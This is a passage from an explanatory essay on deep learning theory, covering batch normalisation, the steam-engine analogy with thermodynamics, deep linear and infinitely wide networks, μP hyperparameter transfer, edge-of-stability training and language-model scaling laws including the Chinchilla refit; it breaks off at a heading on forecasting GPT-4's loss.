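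Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The gradient at the current weights then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient was nearly a hundred times more stable along the direction of a step with batch normalisation than without it. Other ways of rescaling, which give no control over the distribution of a layer's inputs, worked about as well. The researchers also proved, under fairly mild conditions, that adding one batch normalisation layer smooths the loss, but the theorem covers only one layer at one moment of training, which is far from enough to predict a whole run.

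The case against the old explanation is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) also explains the technique's success without appealing to internal covariate shift, while *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes that success to separating the length of the weights from their direction. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (April 2026) was still analysing how the technique behaves in simple linear models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation seems invalid, but adds that the field produces thousands of similarly vague claims every year. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) nevertheless still treats internal covariate shift as a problem to solve.

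Engineers had used batch normalisation very successfully for three years with an explanation that was probably wrong, which supports LeCun's position. But that explanation was a poor guide to what to try next, because it implied that any good substitute would have to steady each layer's inputs. One small experiment cast serious doubt on it, and Rahimi was right that nobody had made such experiments a normal part of the work.

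### The steam engine and thermodynamics

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) gave the field its modern form around 1850.

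Engineers greatly improved the steam engine without Carnot's theory. In the early 1770s, John Smeaton built a small test engine, varied one feature at a time, and roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design. Watt measured how much steam a model engine used and found that most of it was wasted on reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled at every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. From 1811, the mine manager Joel Lean published monthly figures for how much water Cornish engines raised per bushel of coal, and the average roughly tripled in three decades. These people relied on measurement rather than just trying things until something worked, and Smeaton's and Watt's tests look very much like the simple experiments that Rahimi wanted.

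What Carnot added was a limit on every possible heat engine, which nobody could have read off the performance of existing ones. In its modern form,

largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero, at −273 °C. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Watt's engines managed about 3%, so an engineer with this formula could have seen that there was plenty of room for improvement, and also that even a perfect engine of this kind would waste most of its coal. With steam at 180 °C the limit rises to 31%. Cornish engineers had found by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal, and the formula gives a reason, since steam at higher pressure is hotter. Some inventors hoped to do better by replacing the steam with air or alcohol vapour, but at the same temperatures the limit stays the same.

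The theory also later helped engineers design new machines. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideas when he designed his engine in the 1890s. He had to abandon the ideal cycle, but the engine he tested in 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above the efficiency of steam engines at the time.

Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations in the 1860s, decades before anyone built a transmitter. The computer may have come before computer science as a discipline, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Nguyen argues the opposite, that reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding, and cites spaceflight and semiconductors. Both generalisations have too many exceptions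 to be of much use in judging deep learning. Still, more than a century passed between Newcomen and Carnot, so a few decades without a theory are weak evidence that none is possible.

### How deep learning differs from physics

In a more careful version of Rahimi's complaint, Nguyen examines what kinds of understanding are missing. Ignorance alone can't justify the label "alchemy", because doctors and neuroscientists also work with incomplete theories and nobody calls them alchemists.

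Theories in physics often hold far outside the conditions in which people first tested them. The law that describes a falling apple also describes the Moon, which is sixty times as far from the Earth's centre and accelerates 3,600 times less. Few theories of deep learning apply so broadly. Researchers can safely predict, for instance, that a network retrained on new data will tend to forget what it learned earlier, but Nguyen notes that such predictions usually apply only in closely related settings.

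Physicists also often predict a number before it is measured. Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the value implied by Newton's theory, and astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919, when they could have found that he was wrong. Deep learning researchers more often start from a setup that works reliably, try changes to it, and report what improves the results. Several explanations may then fit the improvement, and researchers have usually thought of them afterwards. Comparisons between algorithms also depend heavily on hyperparameters, which researchers often choose by search and intuition, so an apparently better algorithm may just have had better settings. The noise experiment on batch normalisation was an exception, because the accepted explanation implied a result that did not appear.

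But physicists don't derive everything either, as LeCun's example of fluid flow shows. For slow, smooth flow through a pipe, they can use the Navier–Stokes equations to derive the friction factor, which determines how much pressure the flow loses. It is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, which combines the fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the pipe's width. Water moving at 5 centimetres per second through a 2-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 1,000, so the friction factor is 0.064. At 1 metre per second, the Reynolds number is about 20,000 and the flow is turbulent. The derived formula would give 0.0032, but the true value for a smooth pipe is about 0.027, more than eight times as high. Engineers get that value from a curve fitted to experimental data.

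They can rely on the fitted curve because they know from theory which quantities to plot. The equations imply that flows in two smooth pipes have the same friction factor if they have the same Reynolds number, so measurements with water in a narrow pipe also apply to oil in a wide one. A fitted law in deep learning would be equally trustworthy if someone could derive which quantities it depends on and where it stops working. Physics and deep learning both need measurements, and they differ mostly in how much theory supports those measurements.

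Physicists can also choose a level of description that suits the problem. Someone designing spectacles needs to know how a lens bends light rays but can ignore the underlying electromagnetic waves. The essay *Would you say deep learning is mature enough to be taught in high schools?* calls for a similar shortcut, a quantity that changes regularly from layer to layer and lets an engineer design a network with a quick hand calculation. It also notes that optics had 300 years to find its shortcuts. Nguyen considers the lack of such levels of description for deep learning a basic obstacle. When a network does something surprising, researchers often can't tell whether to look for the cause in single neurons, the interaction between layers, the training process or the data.

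### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He claimed that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to encode how strong players think, but the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

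The record fits this claim well, and language models have since strengthened the case for it. But these systems still relied on human knowledge. The chess computer of 1997 judged positions with thousands of hand-designed features. Within days of the claim, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that image networks have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. People built in that assumption because they understood something about images.

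Sutton's argument is also about a different kind of knowledge. He argued against building human knowledge of a particular task into a program, such as a grandmaster's ideas about chess, whereas Rahimi wanted knowledge about the general method, such as how the best learning rate changes as a network grows. That knowledge becomes more valuable as networks get bigger and failed runs get more expensive. Sutton's lesson is also about performance, and good test scores can be a poor guide to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as with the hundred BERT copies.

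Scaling did weaken the incentive to look for explanations. Nguyen observes that engineers once needed better algorithms to get better results, which took expertise and understanding, but can now often use more data and computing power instead. They can also train a system directly on the measure by which they judge it, which physicists and doctors mostly can't do. Theorists feel the effect. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* (2026), by a researcher building a group in the field, opens with questions the author often hears, including whether theory has contributed anything to practice. The author admits to not knowing the answers.

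Nguyen expects this approach to keep working for capabilities but not for alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with their designers' values or for humanity's benefit. Developers can use a benchmark to reward a system for what it does, but alignment also concerns what the system must never do. They also can't find out just by using more computing power whether the system will keep to its intended goals outside its training conditions.

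## What simplified and infinitely wide networks explain, 2014–2026

A few simple theorems of the kind Rahimi wanted already existed, although LeCun doubted that any were specific to neural networks. Theorists had obtained them by simplifying the network until they could solve its equations, either by removing the nonlinear functions between layers or by making the layers infinitely wide. Real networks have nonlinear functions and layers of finite width, so experiments have to show how far each result applies to them.

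### Networks without curved functions

A deep linear network has several layers, each of which only multiplies and adds. A single layer could represent everything the whole stack can, but stacking changes how training unfolds. Suppose the taxi model had two weights, so that *fare = a × b × distance*. It could still produce the same fares, but the slope with respect to *a* would now depend on *b*, and vice versa. If both weights start near zero, both slopes are tiny and the weights barely change at first.

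Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved this kind of training exactly for a restricted case. They split the data into modes, each made up of an input pattern, the output pattern that goes with it, and a strength *s* that measures how closely the two are correlated. In a dataset of living things and their properties, the difference between plants and animals forms a strong mode because it affects many properties at once, while the difference between two kinds of fish forms a weak one.

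For one mode, let *a* be the weight into the hidden layer, *b* the weight out of it, and *u* = *ab* the amount of the mode that the network has learned. With a small learning rate λ, gradient descent changes *a* at the rate λ*b*(*s* − *ab*) and *b* at the rate λ*a*(*s* − *ab*). If the two weights start out equal, these combine into

rate of change of *u* = 2λ*u*(*s* − *u*).

Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, and it stops when *u* reaches *s*. Biologists use the same equation for a population with a limited food supply. Its solution gives the number of steps that *u* needs to grow from *u*₀ to *u*₁:

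*t* = (1 / 2λ*s*) × ln[ *u*₁(*s* − *u*₀) / *u*₀(*s* − *u*₁) ].

The time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength, apart from the logarithm, which varies little. Here is the result for two modes with strengths 4 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.001.

| Step | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 43% | 0.7% |
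| 150 | 98% | 2% |
| 300 | 100% | 29% |
| 400 | 100% | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 96% |

The loss drops, stays almost level for about a hundred steps, and then drops again. Someone watching only the loss might well stop the run at step 200, believing training had finished, when the network had learned only 5% of the weaker mode.

The exact solution requires inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and starting weights that line up with the modes so that the modes don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues tested it without such weights by training networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. The formula fitted the linear network's learning curves reasonably well. It also fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the problem. Their analysis also showed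 that starting from random orthogonal weights keeps a linear network's training time from growing with its depth.

Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants learn broad categories before narrow ones. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce much of that development qualitatively, so the order of learning doesn't depend on nonlinearity.

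These results partly explain where a network's bias towards simple solutions comes from, which Wilson's account of generalisation left open. In a deep linear network, the bias comes from gradient descent, which learns broad patterns first. If training stops early, the network has learned only those patterns, and a network with ten hidden units ends up with the ten strongest modes. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen this bias, and that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first. However, the derivation takes the modes as given. Researchers can calculate them from the data for a linear network, but they have no agreed equivalent for a language model trained on text.

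### Infinitely wide networks

The other simplification keeps the curved functions and lets the number of units in each layer grow without limit. Physicists do something similar with gases, where they can't follow each molecule but can predict the pressure if there are enough molecules.

The central tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. In the taxi model, the first step on the 2-kilometre ride moved *w* from 1 to 2.6, so the prediction for a 5-kilometre ride rose from 5 pounds to 13. That rise of 8 is the learning rate (0.1) times twice the error (2 × 4) times 10. The 10 comes from multiplying the two distances, and it is the kernel for this pair of rides. For a general network *f*,

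*K*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all weights of [slope of *f*(*x*)] × [slope of *f*(*x*′)],

where each slope is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. If *K* is large for two photographs, training on one strongly affects the network's answer for the other.

In an ordinary network, *K* changes during training, so knowing it at the start isn't enough to predict what the trained network will do. But in 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that *K* stays fixed in an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling. Training then reduces to kernel regression, a statistical method that mathematicians already understood. Theorists can therefore calculate the trained network's predictions in advance, which is first-principles understanding in the full sense. Simon and colleagues report that this approach accurately predicts the expected test error of such networks and reproduces double descent.

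*K* stays fixed because the hidden units learn nothing. In a layer of *n* units, the output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by a random sign and by 1/√*n*. This is the usual scaling, and it gives the output a moderate size at the start, when the random signs mostly cancel. If training has to raise the output by 1, gradient descent pushes every unit in the helpful direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With 10,000 units, each one needs to change by only 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 1. With a million units, each needs to change by only 0.001. In the limit of infinite width, the output changes as much as it needs to while no single unit changes at all. The network only learns how to combine detectors that were random to begin with, which researchers call lazy training.

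The remedy is to multiply by 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Each unit then has to change by 1, whether there are 10,000 or a million. The output starts close to zero but can grow normally from there. Several groups found this for networks with one hidden layer, and others extended it to deeper networks by 2021. Training in which the hidden units do change is called rich.

The distinction also matters for networks of ordinary size. Chizat and colleagues showed this in 2019, and Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the target network used. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the loss also fell but the weights barely moved, so two networks can fit the same data with very different internals.

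Lazy networks need more data than real ones, so predictions based on a fixed kernel are often too pessimistic. These predictions may be more accurate for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model's weights. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, models real networks by starting with an infinitely wide one and calculating corrections for finite width. The corrections depend on depth divided by width. This ratio is 0.01 for ten layers of 1,000 units, so the corrections are small, but it is 0.2 for ten layers of 50 units. A network learns no features when the ratio is zero and becomes erratic when it is too high, so the book estimates the best ratio between these extremes.

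It also derives how large the starting weights should be. If each layer made its signal 10% larger, a hundred layers would multiply it by almost 14,000, and if each made it 10% smaller, the signal would almost vanish. Engineers had already found workable starting values by experiment, and Roberts and colleagues gave a reason for them. Their theory mainly covers plain networks of stacked layers. Extending it to transformers, the design behind today's language models, is an open problem.

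### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The rescaling that restores feature learning led to the most useful result in this area. Developers can't try fifty learning rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so they want to find the best one on a small model and reuse it on the large one. With the usual scaling, this often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR10 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The widest network performed very badly at the learning rate that was best for the narrowest.

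They explain why with a linear network that has one input, *n* hidden units and one output. In the usual setup, the weights into the hidden layer start at about 1 and the weights out of it at about 1/√*n*. One training step adds a multiple θ of each incoming weight to the matching outgoing weight, where θ depends on the error. The output then gains θ times the sum of the squared incoming weights, or about θ*n*, which is 100θ for a hundred units and 10,000θ for ten thousand. A lower learning rate for the whole network would prevent the explosion, but then other parts, such as the layer that turns words into numbers, would hardly learn.

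Each kind of layer therefore needs its own rule. Yang and Hu had worked out in 2021 that every scaling which neither explodes nor stalls becomes either lazy or rich as width grows. They called the rich one the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. This is what an engineer should do when making a network ten times wider, if training uses Adam:

| Weights | Learning rate, usual practice | Learning rate, μP | Starting variance, usual practice | Starting variance, μP |
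|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | unchanged | divide by 10 | divide by 10 | divide by 10 |
| To the output | unchanged | divide by 10 | divide by 10 | divide by 100 |

Transformers need one more change, to how they compare words. The engineer then tunes a small model and copies its settings to the large one.

The cleanest test was in machine translation, because both methods had the same computing budget. That was enough to try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 for tuning the full model directly and 35.33 for tuning the small model and transferring the settings with μP. When Yang and colleagues copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

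They also tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the test loss was 1.683, against 1.731 with an established set of hyperparameters. Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning a 40-million-parameter model took 7% of the compute used to train the large one, which performed about as well as an earlier GPT-3 model twice its size. Its validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention (the mechanism by which transformers compare words), and the μP model used more precise arithmetic, so μP may not account for the whole difference.

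Some settings, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer, because the right amount depends on how much data there is and the μP rules depend only on the model's size. The mathematics also covers only changes in width, though transfer to deeper networks, longer training runs and larger batches mostly worked in experiments.

Even for width, the theory doesn't explain why the best learning rate settles at modest widths while the loss keeps improving. It implies that the best settings stop changing once a network is wide enough, and that the network's predictions should too. If the predictions settled just as early, nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues left this difference in timing as a puzzle. Simon and colleagues describe later evidence that a small set of statistics about the weights settles quickly and largely determines the best settings.

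### Could trial and error have found μP?

μP shows the value of theory because it would have been hard to find by experiment alone. Engineers could have measured the best learning rate at several widths and fitted a curve, but that curve would describe only one learning rate for the whole network. In the experiments in *Tensor Programs V*, wide transformers with the usual scaling did worse than μP transformers of the same width even at their own best learning rate, so tuning a single rate wasn't enough. To find μP by trial, engineers would have had to search over separate rules for each kind of layer, at several widths, with little reason to expect that any combination would work.

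The GPT-3 run is another reason to doubt that trial and error would have been enough. Training kept diverging because of numerical problems. Yang and colleagues note that researchers usually respond by changing the hyperparameters. They instead kept the ones from the small model and switched to more precise arithmetic, and they suspect that such good settings would otherwise have been hard to find.

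The objection is stronger if it is about heuristics. The arithmetic with 10,000 units a few paragraphs back contains the main idea of μP and needs no theorems about infinite networks. A clever engineer could have reasoned that every layer should change by a similar amount at any width and worked out most of the table from there. That would still be a derivation from the architecture and the learning rule, though a less rigorous one. The full theory also proves that the limit exists and shows that there are only two kinds of limit to choose from.

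It's hard to tell how much the leading laboratories' current models depend on μP, because the largest developers publish few details of their training methods. Yang and colleagues worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, and one of them, Jakub Pachocki, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Microsoft's post about the research, *µTransfer*, announced a free software package and quoted praise for μP as a step towards removing "some of the black magic from scaling". The chip company Cerebras used μP for some of the language models it released in 2023. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but wrote in 2026 that it still plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

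### Training at the edge of stability

μP relates the best learning rate of one model to that of another, but it doesn't explain what the learning rate does during training. The taxi model gives the textbook answer. Training diverges above a learning rate of 0.25 because of the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weight changes. For a loss of ½*Sx*², where *S* is the curvature and *x* the distance from the minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces *x* with (1 − η*S*)*x*. If *S* is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so *x* changes sign at every step and keeps growing. The taxi loss has a curvature of 8, and 2/0.25 is 8.

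At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. With a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, and *x* becomes about 200 times smaller in fifty steps. Raising the curvature to 210 changes the factor to −1.1, and *x* becomes about 117 times larger over the same number of steps. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these. According to the textbooks, training works only while the sharpness stays below 2/η.

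In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that networks don't behave this way when every step uses the whole training set. The sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then swing back and forth, and the loss goes up. By the textbook calculation training should now fail, but the sharpness drops, the swings shrink, and the cycle repeats. For the rest of the run, in a regime called the edge of stability, the sharpness stays close to 2/η, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run.

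Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the swings stop growing. In a network, the curvature depends on the weights, whereas the textbook analysis treats it as constant. A simple example is the loss ½*sx*², where the curvature *s* is now a weight too. The slope with respect to *s* is ½*x*², which is never negative, so steps can only lower *s*. With a learning rate of 0.01, a swing of size 1 lowers *s* by 0.005 per step, and a swing of size 10 lowers it by 0.5. Once *s* is above 200, the swings grow until they bring it back below 200. They then fade, and in a real network the sharpness starts rising again.

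Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a method for tracking whole training runs. Individual swings are chaotic and hard to calculate, so they calculated only the average path. Averaged over time, the swings to one side cancel those to the other, but their squares don't, and this leaves a steady push towards lower sharpness:

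rate of change of weights = −η × [ slope of loss + ½σ² × slope of sharpness ].

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The researchers found it by solving for the only value that exactly offsets the sharpness's tendency to rise and holds it at 2/η. They call the resulting smooth path the central flow, and also worked out versions for networks that swing in many directions at once and for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam.

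The researchers tested the method on six architectures, including a transformer, using a subset of CIFAR10 and an artificial sorting task. The calculated path generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training, and it accurately reproduced the smoothed loss curve. The value of σ² also matched the measured size of the swings without being fitted to them. For RMSProp, the theory showed that the method steers towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take longer steps. Engineers hadn't designed it to do this, and had thought such methods only adapted to the curvature they met. When the researchers switched the steering off in the equations, training became slower.

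The derivation isn't entirely from first principles, because it assumes that the sharpness stays near 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues took from experiments. No one has yet explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Tests support the method, but it hasn't been proved. It becomes less accurate at high learning rates and with ReLU, a very common activation function that has a sharp corner. It covers only training that uses all the data at every step, whereas large models learn from small batches. Similar behaviour occurs with small batches, but the researchers aren't sure that any single smooth path describes it.

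Calculating a central flow also takes far more computation than training the network, because it requires the loss and its curvature at every point along the way. So although a central flow explains what gradient descent does, it doesn't give developers a forecast. It is more likely to be useful for designing better training methods.

### A nonlinear network solved on paper

Cohen and colleagues never use the fact that the loss belongs to a neural network. By contrast, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, solve for what a nonlinear network can learn from a given amount of data, but make no theoretical claims about the course of training. The Slovenian-language newspaper Primorski dnevnik reported that the result appeared in *Physical Review X* in July 2026, and that Barbier had worked on the problem for more than ten years.

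In this setup, a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network with the same architecture is used to recover the teacher's function from those examples, without access to its weights. The number of hidden units is proportional to the input dimension, and the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Earlier solvable models had been very narrow, infinitely wide, linear or quadratic, or had far fewer examples than weights. The student is also ideal, in that it averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, with each setting counted according to its correct probability given the data.

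The calculation gives the student's average error for any amount of data. With little data, the student learns only a quadratic approximation of the teacher and doesn't recover any of the teacher's individual hidden units. Above a certain amount of data, the student's hidden units begin to match individual units of the teacher, starting with those that affect the output most. In networks with several hidden layers, the earlier layers match before the later ones, and deeper teachers are harder to learn.

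No other method can beat the ideal student on the same data, so the formula sets a limit on performance for this task, as Carnot's did for heat engines. The researchers compared the formula with networks that had 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. When a student network started near the teacher's weights, its error agreed with the formula. A rival model with frozen random features did worse, although it had about three times as many weights.

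Ordinary training didn't always reach the limit. For some teachers, particularly those whose output weights could take only a few fixed values, every training method got stuck at the quadratic approximation. The theory also predicted the error there, and for many teachers Barbier and colleagues expect the time needed to escape to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A real training method may therefore fail even when it has enough data in principle.

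The exact solution requires a rather artificial task, in which a random "teacher" network of known size supplies the labels. The predictions also held with MNIST images as inputs, but the labels still had to come from a teacher network. The assumptions get stricter with depth. With one hidden layer, almost any curved activation function will do, but the solution for three or more layers excludes the standard ones. It also relies on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that mathematicians can't justify in general. Simon and colleagues list many other solved nonlinear models, including some of attention and of networks that learn modular arithmetic, and observe that no common framework unites them.

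### What developers can predict with these results

These results come closest to meeting the first of the four demands on a theory, which is to predict the loss. Theorists can calculate the test error of infinitely wide lazy networks and of Barbier's student networks without a training run, but developers don't deploy such networks. Developers can use μP to choose settings, but it doesn't predict the loss those settings will reach, so they rely on measured scaling laws for that.

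None of the results predicts capabilities or behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Whether training is lazy or rich may affect behaviour, since two networks with the same training loss can have quite different internals and could respond differently to new inputs. The learning rate also affects which solution training finds, through the sharpness. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory quantifies this effect, not its consequences for what the network learns.

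Developers can use μP to choose some training settings, which meets a small part of the fourth demand, but only where the wanted behaviour is a low loss. Its rules depend on the network's width, not on what the data contain, so they would be identical for a model trained on secure code and one trained on code full of security holes.

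## Scaling laws and the search for their cause, 2017–2026

Developers predict the loss of a large language model by measuring the loss of small ones and extending the curve, since they can't calculate it directly. This works because the curve is usually close to a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always divides the other by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, every fourfold increase in data halves the error. Researchers have measured such laws since 2017 but have made less progress in explaining them.

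### Measuring the curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for power laws relating error to dataset size in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of each dataset and searched for the best model size at each step, using about fifty years of computing time on graphics chips. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the number of examples, but much more slowly than theorists had expected. Most theories predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1.

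| | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical theory | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image recognition | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.13 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same exponent, which suggested that the exponent depends mainly on the data. The power law also held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, image networks did no better than guessing. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours.

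Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to transformers and to model size and computing power. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that turn words into numbers, and they trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With plenty of data, the team found

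loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / number of parameters)^0.076,

so doubling the model lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending, but they calculated that the trends eventually would. They predicted that with the best use of computing power *C*, the loss would fall as *C*^−0.05 while the amount of data grew only as about *C*^0.26. Under their law for data, the loss could then fall only as about *C*^−0.03. The predicted loss would therefore eventually drop below the minimum achievable with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point.

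### How to spend a training budget

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size halves the data it can be trained on. Kaplan's fits implied that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

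Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and be trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

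They gave two reasons for the disagreement. First, many of Kaplan's models were very small, and the best model size doesn't follow quite the same trend for small models as for large ones. Second, Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually, and a model does best when the rate reaches its lowest point just as training ends. A model measured partway through a long run therefore does worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point. Using the same schedule for every run made short training look less effective than it is and distorted the estimate of how the best model size changes with the budget.

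One of Hoffmann's methods was to fit this formula to the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the predicted loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue. *A* and α determine how much a finite model adds to the loss, and *B* and β how much finite data adds. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

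For 70 billion parameters, *N*^0.34 is about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. For 1.4 trillion tokens, *D*^0.28 is about 2,520, so the third term is 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric average. The same calculation for Gopher explains what was wrong with it:

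| | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Lost to finite size | Lost to finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because Chinchilla also used a slightly better version of Adam and stored its weights more precisely. But in a smaller and more controlled test, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by Hoffmann's method also beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's.

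Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the compute used for training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer with many users may prefer to train one for much longer.

### A regular law with the wrong constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the constants in Hoffmann's formula were wrong. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly.

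Most of the misfit came from rounding β from its fitted value of 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the researchers averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop before it had found the best constants. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave one exponent as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

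| | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 1.97 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but they imply different ratios of training data to model size. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under Hoffmann's fitted formula and about 20 under the refit. Hoffmann's two other methods had also given about 20, so Chinchilla was well designed. For a larger model, with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.80, which is below the 1.82 that the refit implies is the minimum for any model of this kind.

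*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) supported the refit, using a different method to recover 115 points from the original chart. It confirmed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and found that the uncertainty was over forty times as large as Hoffmann's paper had stated. So the loss does follow a regular curve, but for two years the field's best-known formula for that curve had the wrong numbers. The formula's errors were hard to notice near the models already trained, and grew with distance from them.

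### Forecasting GPT-4's loss
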